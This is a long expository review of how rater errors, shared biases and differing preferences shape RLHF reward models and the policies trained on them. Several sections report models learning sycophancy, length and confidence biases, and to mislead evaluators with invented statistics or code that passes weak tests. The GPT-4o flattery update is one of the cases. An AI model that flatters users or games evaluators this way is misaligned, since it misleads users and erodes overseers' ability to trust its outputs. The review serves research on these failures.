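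The mix of prompts can change whether the average coefficient for length is positive or negative. Suppose the coefficient is 0.6 when users want detail and −0.4 when they want a quick answer. If 70% of prompts call for detail, the average is 0.3. If only 30% do, it is −0.1, even though users' preferences for each kind of prompt are the same. Arena's visitors choose their own prompts, so its average depends on both what they ask for and what they like. Instructions to raters can also affect the average. NVIDIA told its HelpSteer2 raters to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal responses, which should lower the coefficient for length in its data.

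Raters may respond to length even if their average length coefficient is near zero. If half of them have a coefficient of 1 and the other half −1, the first group chooses the longer answer 73% of the time and the second group 27%, which averages to 50%. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, identified differences over verbosity as the most common cause of disagreement, but the study selected cases where raters disagreed, so it cannot show how raters differ overall.

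*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides better evidence on individual differences. It analyses 29,347 ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants, comparing only responses that the same person rated for the same prompt. This prevents differences in how generous raters were, or how difficult prompts were, from affecting the results. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text measures of the qualities participants had been asked about in advance, such as factuality and creativity.

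Some participants also consistently gave length more weight than others. Their general priorities did not predict this weight, but their comments did. Participants who asked for brevity in their feedback rewarded length less than others did, even when they had asked in an earlier conversation, and those who wanted more detail rewarded length more. Developers deciding how long answers should be would therefore learn more by asking users about length than about broad qualities.

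Raters differ, but it is hard to predict each one's choices from these data. Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate a person's taste for length well. The most useful personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by only 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of all participants' pooled choices improved them by 1.11 points.

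## What the mathematics predicts when raters err or differ

Raters misclick, share biases and want different things, but a reward model reduces their judgments to one score per response. Given assumptions about how raters behave, a researcher can calculate what those scores will be and how they will affect a policy trained on them.

### What a single reward assumes

The Bradley-Terry model describes a rater who perceives each response's score with random error and picks the response that seems better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* shows that this behavior gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve) with the same spread for every response. The gap between two responses' rewards therefore reflects how consistently raters choose one over the other, and does not directly measure how much more helpful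 the preferred response is.

A developer who fits one reward to everyone's judgments assumes that raters' mistakes have no consistent direction, that raters favor only what the developer wants rewarded, and that they all share the same underlying scores. Ghafouri and colleagues add that raters must understand the criterion in the same way and hold stable views, and that the task must record those views without distortion. They think these conditions plausibly hold for many comparisons in which one response is clearly better. Most of the theorems below also assume unlimited judgments and a reward model that can give any response any score.

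### Random errors

Suppose raters truly prefer a response 80% of the time, but a fifth of all labels come out reversed because of misclicks and misreadings. The response wins when raters prefer it and the label is right (0.8 × 0.8), or when they prefer the other one and the label is wrong (0.2 × 0.2). That adds up to 68%. In general, if a share ε of labels come out reversed, a true preference *p* appears in the data as

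$$p'=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

| True preference | True reward gap | Preference in the data | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 80% | 1.39 |

As long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed, the preferred response still tends to get more votes, and more data makes up for the lost precision. Suppose the true preference for one response is 80%. With no reversals, a majority of seven raters would pick that response about 97% of the time. If 20% of labels are reversed, its expected share of the votes falls to 68%, and it takes 19 raters to reach 95%. More data does not restore the size of the gap, however, and strong preferences shrink most. A developer who knew the error rate could correct for the shrinkage, but the rate cannot be worked out from the votes alone, because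 a true preference of 68% with no reversals would produce the same split.

Random errors can even reverse the order of two responses if they affect one quality more than another. Suppose raters prefer an accurate answer to an equally well-formatted false one 80% of the time, but facts are hard to check and raters mislabel 30% of these comparisons. The accurate answer then wins only 62% of the time, and the reward for accuracy falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Suppose also that raters prefer a well-formatted answer to an equally accurate plain one 68% of the time and make no mistakes about formatting, so the reward for formatting is 0.75. A reward model that adds the two rewards scores a well-formatted false answer 0.26 above a plain accurate one. Without the errors, the accurate answer would have led by 0.63. This could happen in practice, because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments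 missed most factual errors.

### Shared biases

Suppose raters make no slips but all like a style that the developer did not ask them to reward. One response has a quality advantage of 0.5, and the other gains 0.8 in appeal from the style. The worse response then leads by 0.3 and wins about 57% of comparisons, however many labels the developer collects.

The bias has this effect only if raters share it. If half of the raters liked the style and the other half disliked it just as much, the better response would win 61% of the time, close to the 62% expected with no difference in style.

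Removing careless raters increases the effect of a shared bias on the reward. If the bias gave the worse response a lead of 0.3, reversing a fifth of the labels at random would reduce that lead to 0.18, and the response would win 54% of comparisons. Removing the reversals would restore the full lead and slightly improve agreement between raters.

A bias may also be common to one group of raters, such as those who work for the same vendor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply a formula from survey statistics to this case. If judgments within clusters of *n* raters have a correlation of ρ, then *N* raters provide only as much information as

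$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 48. The margin of error on a 57% preference grows from 3 points to 14, so the result could easily change with different vendors. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has directly measured it among RLHF raters.

### Raters who want different things

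Raters can also answer carefully and still disagree. If 60% prefer one response and 40% the other, the reward model scores the majority's choice 0.41 higher, however much each side cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Leaving it out saves the majority a small inconvenience but could keep a low-income student from learning how to pay for college.

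Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit using only comparisons from users whose preferences differ. Suppose half of users gain 3 points from an answer, relative to the alternative, and half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. Both populations split 50–50, so an algorithm given only the votes must rank the two answers the same way in both.

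Their proof assumes that raters always pick the response they prefer. If each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model instead, people who care more choose more consistently, and the answer would win 61% of comparisons in the first population and 39% in the second. Noise in individual choices therefore reveals something about how strongly raters feel. But a rater who prefers one answer by 5 points already picks it 99.3% of the time, so doubling that preference hardly changes their votes. If 60% of raters prefer one answer by 5 points and 40% prefer the other by 5, the first wins 59.9% of comparisons and has the higher average benefit. If the 40% prefer theirs by 10 points, the first still wins 59.6%, but the second now has the higher average benefit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is impossible to learn average benefit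 from anonymous comparisons in this setting too.

### Borda count

With three or more responses, a reward model has to fit several comparisons at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks the responses by Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The theorem assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to appear in the data.

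The result follows from how the fit works. At the best fit, the share of wins that the model predicts for each response *a*, added up over all its opponents *b*, equals the share it actually had:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\text{ preferred to }b)$$

The left side rises with *r<sub>a</sub>*, so a response with more wins in total needs a higher score, whichever opponents it beat. The researchers' own example shows how this can differ from average benefit. Three groups of raters get these benefits from responses X, Y and Z:

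| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average benefit** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Each response's Borda count includes a comparison with itself, scored as half a win. X beats Y and Z by 60% to 40% each and has more than twice Y's average benefit. The reward model still ranks Y first, because Y beats Z 90% of the time. The best-fitting scores put Y about 0.15 above X, which implies that 54% of raters prefer Y to X, although only 40% do.

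The order also depends on which responses the developer shows to raters. If Z made up less than a quarter of the sampled responses instead of a third, with X and Y equally common, X would come first. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% changes the winner, even with unlimited data. A developer who includes many weak responses may therefore reward answers that reliably beat weak ones over answers that help people most.

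Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 60% who favor X falsely marked Z as better than Y, Y's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and X would win.

Borda count and average benefit rank responses in the same order when opinions vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response. The two rankings are most likely to differ when some people love one response and others get nothing from it, while nearly everyone finds another acceptable, because opinions then vary differently for the two responses.

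Even then, the reward model may score the options almost equally. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The reward model ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average benefit. But with the example's benefit values, medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, a lead of 0.01.

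Average benefit is also a debatable target. Calculating it means assuming that 10 points for one person count as much as 10 points for another, and people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to such people could be dangerous. Borda count gives extreme preferences less weight, which hurts the student who needs the grant but also limits the influence of a fanatical minority.

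In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) take average benefit to users as the target and calculate how much of it a method can lose in the worst case. In their model, each response gives a user a benefit between 0 and 1, and a parameter sets how consistently users choose. If users pick a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 99.3% of the time, and each user makes one comparison, then for every method there is some population in which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average benefit.

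Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee than the best possible method. When its policy must also stay close to the starting model, its worst-case loss can grow exponentially with the consistency parameter. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy whose answers would at least tie, on average, in a vote against any other permitted policy's answers. It matches the best possible guarantee whether or not the policy must stay close to the starting model. These bounds come from deliberately difficult cases and do not predict losses on ordinary prompts.

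### From a reward gap to a policy

Reinforcement learning then acts on whatever gaps the reward model has learned. With a penalty of strength β for leaving the starting model, the policy that maximizes reward is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the style example, the worse response had a lead of 0.3, which multiplies its odds by *e*<sup>0.3/β</sup>. If the starting model writes both responses equally often, the trained policy behaves as follows:

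| Penalty strength β | Odds of the worse response multiplied by | Share of the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 99.8% |

At a penalty strength of 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split, and weaker penalties exaggerate it. The formula gives the same result when one response leads because of its quality.

Strong optimization also makes uniform random errors less important. In the earlier example, the errors reduced the better response's lead from 1.39 to 0.75. At a penalty strength of 0.1, either lead raises the better response's share from 50% to above 99.9%.

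### When training increases agreement with the user

A model can agree with a user in many different ways, and the reward model will score some of them higher than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a policy agree more often with a user's false belief. They let *A* be 1 if a response agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in how often the policy agrees is

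$$P_{\pi}(A=1)-P_{\text{ref}}(A=1)=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance over the starting model's responses is positive when agreeing responses have a higher average weight *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> than correcting ones. Training increases agreement in exactly those cases.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every response that agrees scores 0.3 higher than every response that corrects it. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the trained policy agrees 83% of the time. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, the trained policy agrees 17% of the time. If the starting model never agrees, neither does the trained policy.

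The covariance condition reduces to comparing average rewards when the penalty is strong, but a few exceptional responses can decide the outcome when it is weak. Suppose all agreeing responses score 0.3, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 1. Agreeing responses then have the higher average reward (0.3 compared with 0.1), and at a penalty strength of 1 their share rises from 20% to 22%. At 0.1, their share falls to about 0.2% because the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring corrections. If a few flattering responses were very appealing instead, stronger optimization could increase agreement.

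Shapira and colleagues relate the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses to raters' choices. They pair random agreeing responses with random correcting ones, convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response in each pair into log-odds, and average the results. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the difference in average reward. The type of response that raters choose more often can still have the lower average reward. For example, if 90% of agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons and the other 10% win only 1%, agreeing responses win 54% overall but have a lower average reward than correcting ones.

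If the choices do not fit the model, the bias has to exceed a margin that depends on how badly the model fits to guarantee that agreement earns more reward on average. If the average error is 2 percentage points and all the preference rates are between 10% and 90%, the margin is 0.22, so a steady preference for agreement of more than about 56% would be enough.

As a correction, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

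$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the average weights of the agreeing and correcting responses. In the example with a constant lead of 0.3, the penalty is exactly 0.3, and agreement returns to 20%. The researchers prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the corrected one stays closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. It does not remove the agreement that was there from the start.

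The correction requires information that is hard to get. The developer must detect agreement reliably, even when a response only hints at it, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer must also know which users are wrong, because the penalty would otherwise discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but they cite earlier work in which penalizing agreement reduced sycophancy.

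### Which predictions can be tested

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement. For each prompt that contained a user's doubtful suggestion or challenge, they generated 64 responses with instructions to agree and 64 with instructions to correct the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts and favored correction on most of the others. In both groups of prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several responses moved agreement in the predicted direction. The instructions may also have changed the responses' tone, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the reward gap may come from style.

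Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people who judge replies to their own prompts favor agreement more than independent raters do. A developer could test this directly by showing both groups the same pairs of replies and comparing their choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that fitted scores followed Borda count rather than average benefit. They also trained reward models on real judgments from Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some comparisons favor the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and tested them on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of prompts, the model trained on harmlessness alone on 3.7%, and the model trained on both on 25.1%. This evidence is less specific than the simulation because many ways of combining the two goals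 would give a figure in between. A more specific test would keep the raters and prompts the same, vary the share of weak responses in the training pairs, and check whether the response the reward model scores highest changes as the theorem predicts.

The theorems' least realistic assumption is that each prompt can be treated separately, with unlimited judgments about it. Real datasets often contain one pair per prompt, so a reward model has to generalize from other prompts. It might learn from harmless conversations about hobbies that agreeing with the user is good, then apply this to a medical question where no rater would have rewarded agreement. The theorems about the policy also assume that training reaches the exact optimum, but real training runs do not.

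## What biased judgments do to trained models

Training experiments show what happens when judgments are limited and optimization stops early. Researchers alter labels in a known way, or use labels that are already flawed, and then examine the resulting reward model or policy.

### Adding noise on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, corrupted labels for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering users, using models that are now outdated. For each task, they trained a reward model on human judgments and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model then wrote responses, and they labeled pairs of these responses with one of three kinds of error. They flipped labels at random, chose winners by a Bradley-Terry formula that picks the wrong response more often when the scores are close,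 or added random error to each response's score before comparing the two. They trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO and counted how often its new outputs got higher reward-model scores than its old ones.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, making another 10% of them wrong lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the original with 45% of the labels wrong, but lost to it at 50%, when the labels carried no information. The three kinds of error were about equally harmful at the same rate.

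A rough calculation shows why the losses accelerate as noise increases. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong at random, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to measure a small preference with the same precision. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. Gao and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed, so their models had less information to learn from as noise increased.

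The paper cites a finding that 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences on one benchmark were wrong, which would put some datasets close to the steep part of the curve. But "wrong" here means disagreeing with experts, so some of these preferences may be differences in taste. The experiment also provides little evidence about biases that raters share, because the same reward model defined the correct labels and judged the results.

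Wu found a similar pattern in 2026 with two small reward models trained on Anthropic's 2022 data. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% reversed. The average gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected responses shrank much sooner. For the smaller model, it halved when 16% of the labels were reversed, compared with 33% for the larger one.

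Halving every reward gap has the same effect on the policy as doubling the penalty for leaving the starting model, so a developer can reverse it by lowering the penalty. Errors in how the reward model ranks responses are more serious. Wu tested for these by having each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scoring the picks with the reward model trained on clean labels. The benefit of picking shrank as label noise increased, and at 50% noise the picks were no better than random ones.

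The noisy reward models' top scores still rose as the number of candidates grew. This would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A rising reward during training is therefore no evidence that the labels were good.

Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps. This changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, almost as many as reversing a random half of all labels (44%). The result seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the kind of error hardly mattered, since two of their three methods also put most errors on close pairs. But a rater who guesses on a close pair is wrong about half the time, whereas Wu's labels were wrong every time and so acted as a consistent bias rather than noise. It is harder to explain why reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed only 23%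 of preferences, since the Bradley-Terry loss reacts most strongly when a label contradicts a confident prediction.

### From a slight preference to a strong one

Label noise can also bias the reward model. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were wrong. Random labels do not favor long responses, so this preference must have come from the model or the training process. A developer therefore cannot conclude that raters preferred long responses just because the reward model gives them higher rewards.

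Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with their training data. In training pairs where only one response was structured, for example as a list, the structured one was preferred 65.5% of the time. When the researchers rewrote responses to add structure, the reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs. Across the five features they studied, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

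Part of the increase from 65.5% to 89.5% comes from how preferences are counted. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 57% of the time, and a reward model learns this perfectly. It then scores the longer answer 0.3 higher every time, so counting which answer scores higher gives 100%. This makes a slight preference look absolute, even though the reward model matches the raters' preference exactly. The correlations are better evidence of a real mismatch because they ran in opposite directions for people's choices and the models' choices.

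During reinforcement learning, however, even a correctly learned lead of 0.3 can change the policy a great deal, as Shapira and colleagues showed mathematically for agreement. The evidence for length comes mostly from older experiments. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies in which reward models favored length and policies became wordier, whether trained with a separate reward model or with DPO. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which a model trained using upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer but worse answers.

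These studies show that policies become wordier, but they don't show how much of the increase comes from the raters. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on datasets in which the longer answer wins 50%, 55% or 60% of otherwise equal pairs, then compare the lengths of their outputs.

### What happens when developers penalize length

An obvious correction is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning against a recent reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and repeated each setting four times.

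| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance of stating more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and the rate at which it gave in to users did not change significantly. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

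When a correction removes the reward for one feature, training pushes the policy towards other features that the reward model scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and that reward models also tend to score confident answers higher.

The results show a loss of accuracy more clearly than a shift to confidence. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while trivia accuracy fell by 15. If both figures describe the same questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, mostly because accuracy fell. The penalty may have been so strong that the model left out words it needed to reach the right answer. Distinguishing this from a shift to confidence would require a penalty that shortens answers by the same amount without penalizing hedges more than other words.

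Correcting a finished reward model for length bias can also make it favor shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates how reward varies with length across many prompts, then subtracts that effect. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction.

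This can happen because some prompts need longer answers than others. Suppose essays average 500 words with a reward of 2, quick answers average 20 words with a reward of 0, and length doesn't affect reward among responses to the same prompt. Length and reward are still strongly correlated across all responses, so the method subtracts points for length, and a full essay scores lower than a shorter one. This correction is unnecessary because a policy only generates responses to the prompt it is given, and length doesn't affect the reward among those.

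Subtracting the average preference for length can make a reward model undervalue detail where people want it, even if the average is estimated accurately. In the earlier example, the coefficient for length is 0.6 on the 70% of prompts that call for detail and −0.4 on the rest, for an average of 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 everywhere brings the average to zero but leaves coefficients of 0.3 and −0.7, which are wrong for both groups. The longer answer's predicted share of wins falls from 65% to 57% where users want detail, and from 40% to 33% where they want a quick answer.

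The closest measured drawback is on school mathematics problems, where writing out the steps can help. When the corrected reward models chose among several answers, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of the five models. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell for two models and rose for two others. Another published method, which finds and removes a feature's direction inside the reward model, did better, improving results for four of the five.

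Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections. Five made results worse in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the policy's results, but the studies did not report enough about other features to rule out substitution. No study measured the trained policy's confidence. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, because the outcome also depends on the starting model. They recommend optimizing at least two different models against the corrected reward and checking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy.

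### Wrong answers that evaluators approve

Raters cannot reward accuracy if they cannot recognize it. Wen and colleagues tested whether, in that case, RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They used language models that are now outdated and two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general chatbot votes from Arena. In the programming task, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule predicted people's verdicts almost as well as one person's verdict predicted another's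 (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
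|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions does not explain why evaluators approved more wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance.

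Evaluators seemed to try as hard when judging the trained model's outputs. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so the result was not caused by a few easily misled people.

Changes in the outputs may explain this. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer but ended up supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations were more believable. In one example, it supported a wrong claim about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program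 that passed the evaluator's tests passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program was also wrong and failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

The evaluators could check only a few claims because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. They judged poorly even before RLHF, with an error rate of over 40%. The experiment is therefore most relevant to raters who cannot check what they are judging.

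Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a more serious problem. During training, the reading model was given only the beginning of each story. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. Neither could connect an answer to the text, so training could reward persuasive arguments but hardly any correct ones.

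Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. With the same setup as the original study, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The new model learned little when they shortened the stories again, so access to the story accounts for much of the improvement. The original study's first author told them that the reward models saw no story because human judges in earlier work had not had the whole story either.

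This failed replication weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It does not weaken the finding that evaluators approved more wrong outputs, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more convincing when it is wrong. Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that the original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

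*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language also became more common.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a public product involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the model on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that it flattered them. The company withdrew the update and explained what had happened in two posts, the first on 29 April and a longer one by 2 May.

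In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to the second, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the combination had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

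Before releasing a new model, OpenAI has experts talk to it as a last sanity check, informally called "vibe checks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of these testers said the model seemed slightly off. Their instructions covered tone and style but did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the update to a small share of users, who reacted positively, and it decided to release it.

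That trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had added to training. If users click thumbs-up when a model flatters them, a flattering model will score well both in training and in the trial. The testers were a more independent check, but they were few and could describe their concern only vaguely.

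The case fits experiments in which people gave higher ratings to chatbots that took their side, but it doesn't establish that thumbs-up clicks caused the flattery. OpenAI changed several things at once and withdrew them together. The new reward might have favored flattery directly, or any additional reward might have had the same effect by weakening the main one's influence. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by retraining the model with one change left out at a time, or by replacing the clicks with an unrelated signal of equal weight.

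The clicks also differ from hired raters' judgments. Users choose whether to click, see one response at a time and judge answers to their own messages. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led real products to mislead people, but doubt that training on hired raters' judgments does so to the same degree.

### Finding and correcting suspect labels

Developers can look for bad labels before training the final reward model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how much each label helps or harms a reward model's predictions on a small set of trusted examples:

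$$I(d)=-\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(d)$$

Here ∇ℓ(*d*) is the gradient of the loss on label *d*, *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, and ∇*L*<sub>trusted</sub> is the gradient of the loss on the trusted examples. A positive score means that giving the label more weight would worsen the predictions on those examples.

The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses. In a second version, they reversed 4.17% to favor sycophantic responses. The method ranked a randomly chosen altered label as more suspect than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other methods that score each label did so about 60% of the time.

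They then applied the length version to the original labels and had people check the 100 most suspect ones. The checkers considered 47 of these labels wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. The method is therefore a good way to choose which labels to recheck, but automatically reversing all 100 would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct ones wrong.

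The trusted examples also determine what counts as a bias. For length, Min and colleagues used examples in which the preferred response was short and helpful. If some users want long answers, the method will flag their honest choices too. When the trusted examples came from HelpSteer2 instead, the figure for length fell from 80% to 62%.

Filtering out close pairs needs no trusted examples, but it works only if errors are concentrated in those pairs. Gao and colleagues kept pairs for which their reward model was at least 80% confident of the winner (a reward gap of at least about 1.4). This improved the trained model when close pairs had more errors, even though it removed over half of the data. It did not help when errors were completely random, and so just as common among clear pairs. The test was also easier than filtering in practice, because the confidence came from the reward model that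 defined the truth, which developers don't have.

### Balancing the data or adding judgments

Developers can add pairs that teach the reward model not to favor a feature, instead of removing labels. The pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added reduced the reward models' conflicts with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, while accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. They helped with jargon but not with structure. The overall gain was modest, and it was measured in reward models, not in policies trained with them.

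Collecting three judgments of each pair instead of one would cut a 20% rate of independent errors to about 10%, but it would triple the cost of labeling. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a drop of that size raised the win rate by less than 10 points. By the rough formula for noise, three single judgments of different pairs carry about 1.7 times as much information as three judgments of one pair. OpenAI's preference for single judgments therefore makes sense if new pairs are easy to produce. Repeated judgments are more useful when a developer needs a reliable test set or wants to find out where raters disagree.

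### Giving raters better tools

Tools can help when raters are biased because they can't check an answer, though they made little difference on subjective questions in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* comparison. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could write tests and run the code, yet their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% because training had rewarded programs for passing the kind of simple tests they wrote. Wen and colleagues note that most research on AI assistance for raters has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A useful test would be to give raters the assistance while they label the training data, train a policy on their judgments, and have people without time limits check the policy's answers.

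Developers could also train the raters. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, a non-expert weighed qualities such as correctness and verbosity differently from an expert. Using the influence scores to adjust the non-expert's weights raised agreement with the expert's labels by 15.8 points, but raised the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2 points. The simulated non-expert followed every adjustment exactly and scored each quality just as the expert did, which real raters would not do.
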